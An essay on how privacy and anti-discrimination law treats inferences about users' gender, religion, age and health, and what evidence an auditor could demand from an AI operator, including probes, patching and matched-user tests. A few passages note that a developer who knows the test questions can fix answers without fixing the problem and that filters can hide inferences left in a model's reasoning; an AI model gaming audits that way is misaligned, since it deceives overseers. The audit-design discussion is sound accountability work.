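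The operator fitted the eraser on 200,000 conversations, each with a recorded label of "man" or "woman". In those conversations, no linear predictor that reads one token's erased activations at the input to any layer of model version 4.2 has a lower expected convex loss in predicting the label than the best constant guess. In 20,000 conversations with other users, none of the twelve nonlinear classifiers listed in the annex was more than 2 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common label.

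## What existing laws against inference ask a company to prove

Several laws already restrict what companies may infer about people. Legislators wrote most of them for cameras, databases, employers and lenders, so they concern a company's purposes, records and decisions rather than a model's activations.

The main European rules don't protect the netball player either, because their lists of sensitive facts don't include gender. They do include religion, so a better test case is a user whose stored note says "orders halal lunches", which suggests that he is Muslim.

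### Emotions and biometric data in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains two bans that use the word "infer". Article 5(1)(f) forbids companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) forbids systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their political, religious or philosophical views, or whether they belong to a trade union.

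Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and amendments in 2026 added two more prohibited practices without removing either, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No fine under either ban appears to have been published so far, so the wording and the official guidance are the best evidence of what the bans cover.

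That guidance is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines apply the emotion ban only to systems that use biometric data, such as facial expressions, body movements and typing rhythm. The ban does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. A call center therefore breaks the ban if it tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition, but not if it scores the anger in their emails. The guidelines are not binding, as Freshfields (2025) notes, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

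The bans also depend on what a system is for. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions, and defines biometric categorization similarly. An investigator would look at the sales material, the operator's instructions, the type of input and the fields in the output. If a vendor sells recruiters a video tool that displays a "candidate stress" score, the score is strong evidence of a breach even if the tool is very bad at detecting stress.

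A text assistant that privately estimates a user's religion while recommending a restaurant very probably breaks neither ban, since it uses no biometric data and its purpose is to recommend a place to eat. The guidelines' treatment of text suggests that writing style is not a behavioral characteristic in the way typing rhythm is, although someone could argue that it is, since models can now sometimes identify anonymous authors by it.

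Assistants that process speech directly are harder to classify. If a school's careers assistant has instructions to notice when a student sounds anxious and soften its advice, it probably falls under the emotion ban. If the model does this without instructions, the operator can argue that the system's purpose was careers advice. A guess at the speaker's gender would not break Article 5(1)(g), because gender isn't among the traits it lists.

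These bans come closest to requiring that an inference be "not stated" and "not used". A system built to infer emotions or beliefs has to output the result, usually as a label, a score or a decision. An operator could comply without knowing what its model infers internally.

A 2025 Illinois law on AI in therapy is not limited to biometric data. It bars licensed professionals from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states", which, read literally, includes detecting them from text. But it regulates therapists and the services they offer, not AI assistants in general.

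### Facts that reveal other facts

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the AI Act doesn't ban may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, beliefs or politics, or that concern their health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

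In 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the EU decided whether the legal protection for sensitive data covers facts that can be deduced from other data. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including details of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could use it to deduce the official's sexual orientation.

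The court held that publishing data from which readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation counted as processing sensitive data under Article 9. The article's wording had left some doubt, because data "concerning" sexual orientation might need a closer link to the fact than data "revealing" a belief. The court rejected that distinction because the GDPR itself defines data concerning health as data that reveal someone's health status, and because a narrow reading would undermine the stronger protection Article 9 is meant to give.

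A later case, C-21/23, involved a pharmacy selling medicines through Amazon. URM Consulting's *Are you Processing Special Category Personal Data Without Knowing It?* reports that the court treated the orders as health data regardless of whether the information was correct or the seller meant to use it.

On this reading, the note "orders halal lunches" may be sensitive data as soon as the operator stores it, before any model reads it. The rule is therefore closest to the "not recoverable" claim, since it depends on what someone could deduce from the data. A failed probe would not be a defense, because the note would still reveal the user's religion.

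The law requires the company to have a valid exception for holding the data, and the GDPR puts the burden of demonstrating compliance on the company. The company doesn't have to make the fact unrecoverable. The most useful evidence would be a record showing that the user explicitly consented to this use of the note. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

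The two rulings do not settle how strong a clue must be to count as sensitive data. A partner's name is nearly conclusive evidence of a person's sexual orientation, but a preference for halal food is weaker evidence of religion, and an interest in Middle Eastern history is much weaker still. If any change in the odds were enough, nearly every conversation would contain sensitive data and the category would serve no purpose. A court would probably have to set a threshold, and none of the tests in the earlier sections can determine what it should be.

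### Intended inferences

The UK kept almost the same wording after leaving the EU, but its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reads it more narrowly. Under the ICO's *What is special category data?*, an inference counts as sensitive data if the company intends to make it or to treat someone differently because of it. For example, a social media post saying that the user is at a place of worship is unlikely to be sensitive data on its own, but it becomes so if the platform decides to infer the user's religion from it or to target advertising on that basis.

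The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) used to consider how certain an inference was. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data*, an inference made with "a reasonable degree of certainty" counted as special category data, but an "educated guess" did not unless the company had set out to make it. The difference between a 60% and a 95% estimate could therefore have decided a case. The ICO dropped that test in April 2024. Its draft guidance on automated decisions, *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, updated in March 2026, repeats that the deciding factor is intention, even if the inference is wrong. A company that profiles its users' religion therefore can't defend itself by showing that its inferences are inaccurate.

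Suppose an operator instructs its assistant to adapt job suggestions to each user's likely religion. The instruction proves intent, so nobody needs to examine the model. If the assistant does the same thing without being instructed to, that evidence of intent is missing.

A third operator might learn from a matched-user test that the halal note changes the job suggestions, and leave the assistant unchanged. The ICO's guidance doesn't address whether knowingly tolerating an inference amounts to intending it. A regulator could reasonably argue that it does, at least once the operator has had time to fix the problem. Otherwise an operator would be safer not running the test. The operator might also face a claim under discrimination law, which can apply without intent to discriminate.

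California's privacy law makes a similar distinction. It gives consumers the right to limit how companies use their sensitive information, but exempts information that a company processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. The sentence on inference in OpenAI's privacy policy closely follows this wording.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 defines health data to include information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning, if the company processes it to link a consumer with a health condition. This clearly covers a shop that scores customers on how likely they are to be pregnant. It is much less clear that it covers an estimate that exists only while a model writes an answer, unless the company uses or records that estimate.

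These purpose tests come closest to asking a company to prove that sensitive inferences are "not used", but they cover only deliberate use. The evidence is mostly documents, such as system instructions, training objectives, internal messages and the list of fields in a user profile.

### Proposed EU rules for sensitive data inside models

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A leaked draft would have narrowed the Article 9 prohibition, according to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy*. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* that the published version did not change the definition of sensitive data. The proposal would therefore not overturn the ruling on indirect disclosure.

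The EU's Digital Omnibus proposal would add an exception to the GDPR for developing and operating AI. A company using it would have to take measures to avoid sensitive data, and remove any it found in its training data or its model (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals*, 2025). If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to stop the data from being used to produce outputs or reaching third parties. The company would thus have to meet something close to the "not recoverable" standard, unless that was too hard, in which case "not used" and "not stated" would be enough.

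The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, want a tighter exception. The Council's explanatory note of April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), limits it to cases where the company did not initially intend to process sensitive data. The Council's draft negotiating text of June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), allows the fallback only if removing the data is technically impossible or takes "manifestly disproportionate effort", for example because the company would have to re-engineer the model. The company would also have to document its assessment and have processes to monitor and demonstrate that its protections work.

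This comes unusually close to requiring the kind of evidence described in earlier sections. A company that claimed to have removed someone's diagnosis from a model could be asked for the results of attempts to extract it. A company that relied on the fallback would need to test the model's outputs, ideally backing those tests with interventions.

However, the exception would do little to permit the halal note. It covers data about identifiable people that ended up in a model by accident, whereas the general association between halal food and Islam is not personal data about anyone. The June draft also says the exception does not cover sensitive data that people provide to the system once it is in use, so an operator would still need consent or another existing exception for what users type.

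None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks will start once the European Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), and the final conditions may differ from the June draft.

### Rules against acquiring information

Some US laws try to keep certain facts from decision-makers. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) forbids employers from requesting, requiring or purchasing workers' genetic information, including family medical history. Regulation B, which implements the federal law against lending discrimination, generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex.

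| Event | Employer under GINA | Lender under Regulation B | Equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the fact | Forbidden, with exceptions | Forbidden, with exceptions | A question to the user, or a search for the answer |
| Learning it without asking | Usually allowed if inadvertent | Allowed, and the lender may keep it on file | A message or note in which the user mentions it |
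| Guessing it | No general rule | No general ban | A latent inference |
| Basing a decision on it | Forbidden | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Different advice |

GINA's regulations define "request" broadly enough to include searching the internet in a way that is likely to turn up genetic information, and listening in on conversations to obtain it. A manager who asks an employee "How are you?" and learns that the employee's mother has cancer has not broken the rule, but one who follows up with probing questions may have.

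A case from Georgia shows how little proof such a rule can require. A logistics company asked two workers for cheek swabs to find out who had been leaving feces in its warehouse. The tests cleared both men, who sued under GINA, and in 2015 a jury awarded them about $2.2 million. They had to prove only that the company had asked for the swabs, not that it had learned anything about their health.

Parts of this apply easily to an assistant. Its questions, searches and additions to its stored notes all leave records that an investigator can read. If an assistant responds to "plays netball" by asking whether the user is in a women's league, when the answer doesn't affect the career advice, it is doing roughly what the manager who asked probing questions did.

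But a ban on acquiring information would protect an assistant's users less than it protects workers. An employer who can't ask about a genetic condition will often never find out. An assistant gets most of its cues from what users volunteer, so a ban on asking wouldn't cover the netball note. Lenders are in a similar position because an applicant's first name often reveals their sex. Regulation B deals with this by forbidding lenders to base a decision on sex.

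The law has practical reasons for leaving a loan officer's private guesses alone, but they apply only partly to a model. Nobody can inspect the officer's thoughts, or have the officer decide the same application thousands of times with different hobbies listed. An auditor with white-box access can inspect a model's internals and run that test, so a rule on using such guesses is easier to enforce against a model than against a person. This access is a weaker argument for banning the guesses themselves, because probes and decoders still struggle to distinguish an estimate the model has made from information it could use to make one.

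### Duties to infer age and distress

Other rules and safety measures push companies to make inferences. Regulation B, for example, forbids lenders to use an applicant's ethnicity, race or sex, but it requires mortgage lenders to ask for this information so that regulators can monitor lending. If an applicant refuses to give it, the lender must, as far as possible, record it from visual observation or surname.

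Age is the clearest case for chatbots. In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing a system in ChatGPT that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, and their stated age. Accounts predicted to belong to minors get extra safeguards, and misclassified adults can prove their age, for instance with a selfie.

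Mistakes are unavoidable at this scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a million users are minors, and that a system correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It will flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it flags will be adults. Some of those adults will then submit a photograph of their face to correct the error.

Asking users for their age can replace some of this guessing. Starting in 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in 2025, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during device setup and pass an age bracket to apps. But an app developer who has clear and convincing information that the bracket is wrong must use that information instead, so inference can still matter.

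California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. New York has required a protocol for detecting such expressions since November 2025. A system that reacts only to explicit statements will miss some people who need help. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. To produce that estimate, OpenAI had to classify conversations by a fact about the user's mental health.

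A blanket ban on inferring health would forbid screening conversations for signs of distress. The GDPR has an exception in Article 9 for protecting someone's life, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent, and most people typing to a chatbot are capable. An operator that screens every conversation may therefore need explicit consent or a specific law that authorizes the screening.

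A workable ban would have to list the inferences it permits and what the operator may do with them. An operator might be allowed to estimate a user's distress to offer a crisis line, but not to choose advertisements or add to the stored notes. The operator would then have to show that its system detects distress reliably and that the estimate affects nothing outside the permitted uses. It could not also claim that health is "not represented", at least if the assistant itself detects the distress.

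The operator could have a separate classifier make the estimate, with its own records and restricted access. An auditor could then check directly what the classifier estimated and which parts of the product received the result. The assistant might still make its own estimate from the same messages, so the auditor would also have to test the assistant's answers.

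## What an auditor could realistically demand

A company that estimates age or distress with a separate classifier can list that classifier, log its outputs and switch it off. It can't do any of this with an estimate that forms inside the main model while the model writes an answer. An audit should treat the two separately, because an auditor can use ordinary business records to answer most questions about the classifier but very few about the model.

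### Components that output an attribute

Age classifiers, advertising segments and "gender" fields in stored profiles all produce or hold values that other software reads, so an auditor can ask for a list of every field the operator stores about a user, a data-flow document naming the programs that write and read each field, and the access logs. These records can be good evidence that, for example, no field holds gender and only the crisis-line feature has ever read the distress score.

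Documents describe the product as its engineers understand it, so the auditor should also test it. The auditor could open 200 accounts that mention netball and 200 that mention rugby, then compare everything the operator has stored about them a week later. If 180 netball accounts but only 20 rugby accounts are put in "segment 4417", the segment depends on either the sport or an estimate of gender, and the operator has to explain which. The auditor can also have the operator switch off the age classifier. If test accounts made to look like minors' still get extra safeguards, another part of the system is estimating age.

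Some records are harder to classify. A free-text note that reads "she plays netball" records gender in its pronoun, which a search of field names would miss. Many recommendation systems store each user as an unlabeled list of numbers computed from past behavior. That list belongs in the inventory because it outlasts the conversation, but an auditor would need a probe and a baseline to find out whether it reveals gender, as with activations.

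Logs cover only what the operator chose or was required to record. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as amended, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events it lists concern risks, monitoring and substantial modifications, not what a model concluded about a user. A general careers assistant also may not count as high-risk.

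### The access each claim requires

For the main model, the evidence depends on how much the operator lets the auditor see. Besides black-box and white-box access, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code, deployment details and the developer's own test results. The four claims need different combinations:

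| Claim | Access needed | Test | Finding it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | Black-box access, plus deployment logs that include stored notes and hidden reasoning | Search random samples for statements of the attribute | "We found no statement of an inferred gender in 3,000 answers, 3,000 notes and 3,000 reasoning texts." |
| Not used | Black-box access for matched users, white-box access for interventions, and training records | Swap the sport, then swap only the internal estimate | "On careers questions, changing the estimate of gender we located changed the rate of nursing suggestions by less than 2 points." |
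| Not represented | White-box access and training records | Compare pre-registered probes with a text baseline, and run a positive control | "The listed probes predicted gender less than 2 points better than word counts did." |
| Not recoverable | Deployment logs and all stored text | Try to predict the attribute from everything the operator holds | Usually an adverse one: "Anyone who has the stored notes can estimate gender." |

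An erasure certificate could add a finding about linear predictors, but it would not rescue the last claim while the operator keeps the notes.

The auditor needs training records to find out whether the developer penalized mentions of gender in the model's reasoning or trained the model on the auditor's own questions. Either would make a clean result much less informative.

An audit should still start with black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the least an audit should have, because it gives concrete evidence about a particular system and works whatever the system's internal design. Casper and colleagues explain why an audit shouldn't stop there. An AI system accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers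 to them without fixing the underlying problem. The auditor also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A filter that deleted "as a young woman" from every answer would hide an inference still stated in the model's reasoning.

In January 2024, outside audits of leading proprietary models were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access and a few documents such as model cards.

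Casper and colleagues are too optimistic about one white-box test for whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. They argue that if a classifier could not tell from the model's activations whether a user had revealed themselves to be conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample answers. That is true, but an auditor would almost never get this result, because the activations retain what the user wrote whether or not the model panders. For most audits, an intervention is the more useful white-box test.

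### Testing can require the sensitive fact

To train a probe for religion, an auditor needs conversations labelled with each user's religion. The GDPR's rules on sensitive data restrict the collection and use of those labels. Those rules don't cover gender, so the netball audit, which concerns gender, would only have to follow the ordinary rules on personal data.

The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, a new Article 4a extended this exception to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models because, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), harmful bias can arise there too. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The operator must secure the data, keep other parties from accessing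 it, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

A matched-user test with invented users doesn't require data on any real person's religion, so an operator could hardly justify collecting it for that test. Real data is easier to justify for probes, because Holmov and colleagues' probes transferred badly from planted cues to natural conversations.

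The rule against access by other parties may apply to an outside auditor, although one working under contract could argue that it doesn't. To be safe, the auditor could write the test, have the operator run it, and receive only totals. The auditor would then have to trust that the operator ran the right code on the right data.

The exception also covers only bias likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Testing whether a halal note changes someone's job suggestions fits that description well, while testing whether the model forms an estimate of religion that changes nothing fits it poorly. Article 4a is therefore more useful for auditing "not used" than "not represented", and it does not require anyone to run either test.

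Critics worry that the exception is too wide. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping its scope clearly limited and allowing only strictly necessary processing, according to the National Law Review. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, lists sensitive data among the areas where the final law weakens or complicates safeguards. An outside auditor, however, is more likely to find the rule too strict. Where it obstructs a test, the simplest alternative is to recruit volunteers who explicitly consent to the use of their conversations and information about their religion.

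### Testing the system that people use

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the results of black-box audits as faithful to how a system would behave in practice. This holds only if the auditor queries the system that users get, which consists of the model's weights, the system prompt, the memory feature, the filters and any software that chooses between models. The netball note reaches the model through the memory feature, in whatever format the operator uses, so an auditor who types "the user plays netball" into the bare model is testing a different system.

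An operator can help by publishing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. The auditor records the hashes of the weights, the system prompt and the filter settings, and the operator logs the hashes of those files with every answer it serves to the public. Since the operator writes the log, the auditor should also send a few thousand of the test questions through ordinary customer accounts and check that nursing comes up about as often as it did in the audit. A developer set on concealment could still defeat many internal checks.

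After an operator updates a model's weights, a gender direction found in the old model may not match anything in the new one, so the auditor has to find the gender estimate again before testing its effect. Operators also often serve different versions to different users at once, so the auditor must either test each version or limit the finding to one of them.

Repeated testing also requires a larger sample. With the roughly 10,700 answers per version worked out earlier, a model with no gap still fails one audit in five. An operator that updates its model every month would have a 93% chance of at least one undeserved failure a year. About 22,300 answers per version would reduce the chance of an undeserved failure to 1% per audit, or 11% a year. A model that should fail could also pass by luck if the operator repeats the test often enough, so the operator should have to publish every attempt.

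### Meta's housing advertisements

The closest precedent for such an audit concerns advertising. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics, such as race and sex, to choose which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to make the audience that saw each advertisement more like the audience the advertiser had targeted.

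The agreement defines this with a number. Variance is the distance between the make-up of the people eligible to see an advertisement and the make-up of those who saw it. If women account for 50% of the eligible audience and 62% of the views, the variance for sex is 12%. (The eligible audience counts heavy users of Facebook more, since they see more advertisements of every kind.) Coverage is the share of advertisements whose variance stays within a limit, and Meta had to raise it in stages during 2023. For advertisements with more than 1,000 views, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consulting firm that served as outside reviewer, gives these targets and results:

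| Attribute and variance limit | Target for April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for advertisements with at least 300 views. Smaller ones didn't count.

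Meta keeps neither stated nor inferred race in its user database, so an auditor who checked only its stored fields would have found nothing to object to. The department's case was based on who saw the advertisements, and measuring that required an estimate of race. Meta makes the estimate from people's surnames and the areas where they live, adds random noise to the totals, and is supposed to keep no lasting record of anyone's race. A blanket ban on inferring race would have outlawed the measurement used to enforce the settlement.

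The way an auditor estimates users' traits affects the audit's result. Meta assigns people to a racial group using a probability threshold of 50%, and Guidehouse found on synthetic data that moving the threshold changes variance and coverage. Guidehouse accepted 50% because researchers and regulators commonly use it. An auditor who estimates users' gender from their first names would face the same choice, and should set the threshold before seeing any results.

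Guidehouse's own figures matched Meta's exactly, but the firm received totals for each advertisement, not data about individual users, so the match shows only that Meta did its final sums correctly. To check the earlier steps, the firm tested Meta's process on 10 million invented combinations of surname and area. It also recalculated coverage, counting every advertisement with a suspiciously small sample or inconsistent view counts as a failure. For race at the 10% limit, this lowered coverage from 83.8% to 83.0% among advertisements with at least 300 views, still above the 80.1% target.

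The Justice Department also said in its January 2023 announcement of the targets that Meta had to give the reviewer any information necessary to verify compliance, and that the court would settle any dispute over what that included. An auditor of an AI model would need a similar arrangement, because the operator will sometimes refuse access that the auditor considers essential.

The agreement was due to run until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the latest for May to August 2024. The page has no results for the remaining 22 months of the term.

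In a separate case, Meta has since accepted a much larger settlement with 29 states over harms to children, which a federal judge approved on 26 August 2026. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* puts it at about $12.2 billion over ten years, and possibly $17.1 billion. Meta must develop and test a model that identifies users under 13, remove the accounts it finds and report on the results every year. The model is an explicit component, so an auditor can check it in the ways described above. Meta and a committee of the states will choose the auditor, who will have "expansive access to information and resources", according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

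### A sample demand for the netball case

A regulator could borrow the numerical target, the outside reviewer and the regular reports from the housing settlement, and add the internal tests that a language model makes possible. For a careers assistant whose operator forbids it to infer gender, the demand might look like this:

| Item | Demand |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Gender, when the user has not stated it |
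| Prompt range | First messages in English that ask for careers advice, with one stored note about a sport |
| Cues | 40 sports in 20 pairs, each pairing a sport played mostly by women with a similar one played mostly by men. The auditor keeps half of the pairs secret |
| Outcome | Whether the answer suggests a caring job such as nursing |
| Margin | 2 percentage points for the effect that runs through the model's estimate of gender |
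| Number of pairs | 22,300, each built on a different message, plus a reworded version of each netball-type note |
| Internal tests | Patch the gender estimate from each version into the other, and repeat the test on a copy of the model deliberately trained to use gender |
| Record inventory | Every field, segment, note and stored list of numbers that the conversation can affect, with random samples of 3,000 answers, 3,000 notes and 3,000 reasoning texts |
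| Retest trigger | Any change to the weights, system prompt, memory format or filters, and at least every four months |

The margin applies only to the part of the gap caused by the model's estimate of gender. Suppose the assistant suggested nursing to netball players 5 percentage points more often than to rugby players, and patching showed that the gender estimate caused 1 of those points. The assistant could pass if the confidence interval for that effect stayed inside the margin. The operator would still have to publish the 5-point gap, because it might leave women worse off even if the model never used gender. An operator that refuses white-box access would have to keep the whole gap within 2 points and accept a weaker finding.

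The copy trained to use gender is the positive control for patching. Probes help locate the model's estimate of the user's gender, but the auditor doesn't require that they find nothing, since a capable model will probably form some estimate from the user's sport.

If the assistant passes, the operator may publish a statement like this one:

"The auditor tested English-language careers advice from version 4.2. The model's estimate of a user's gender, as far as the auditor could locate it, changed how often the assistant suggested a caring job by less than 2 percentage points. The auditor found no written inference of gender in the sampled answers, notes and reasoning. The assistant may still estimate a user's gender."

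The operator may not shorten this to "our assistant does not infer gender".

### Objections from developers and critics

Developers will object to the cost. The demand requires five versions of each conversation (two sports, one rewording and two patched runs), or about 111,500 answers. At 600 tokens per answer and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, generating them would cost about $670. Even if scoring cost ten times as much, the total would stay below $10,000. Staff time for the internal tests would cost far more, and a small company that rents its model from another firm couldn't run those tests. The supplier should run them once for all its customers, and each customer should test its own system prompt and memory. Discussing the housing settlement, the civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias had never been a question of feasibility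 but "a question of will". He was talking about an advertising system whose results Meta could count directly, so his remark supports the matched-user test better than it supports patching.

The risk of leaks is a more serious objection, because stolen weights can't be taken back. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce it. The auditor can work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or develop tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would add legal protection. Employees already have similar access and often move to competitors, so a supervised auditor need not add much risk. Google argued in 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs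 and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The netball case is a counterexample, because proof there requires an intervention.

Privacy is the developers' weakest objection in this case. The test users are invented, volunteers can supply the conversations used to train probes, and the auditor can sample stored notes after the operator removes names. The objection is stronger for religion or health, where an auditor may have to accept totals with added noise, as Guidehouse did.

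Critics can fairly call the demand too weak because it covers only one attribute, one kind of cue and one kind of question. Tonneau and colleagues found that gaps can reverse when a name or a dialect replaces another cue. An assistant could pass and still give women lower salary figures. The auditor can reduce this problem by adding randomly chosen cues and questions to each retest without telling the operator in advance. The statement should list these additions and how many answers the auditor collected for each.

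They may also distrust an auditor the operator helped choose. Meta proposed Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented. Giving the regulator a veto is better than leaving the choice to the operator, and having the regulator pick from an approved list would be better still.

Another complaint is that companies will advertise a narrow finding as a broad one. The 2026 settlement bars Meta from making further false or misleading statements about its safety features, and a breach could bring the company back to court. To discourage misleading advertising, a regulator could attach the same condition to the permitted statement. An operator that passed the careers test and then advertised an assistant that "never guesses who you are" would be in breach even if every test result were accurate.
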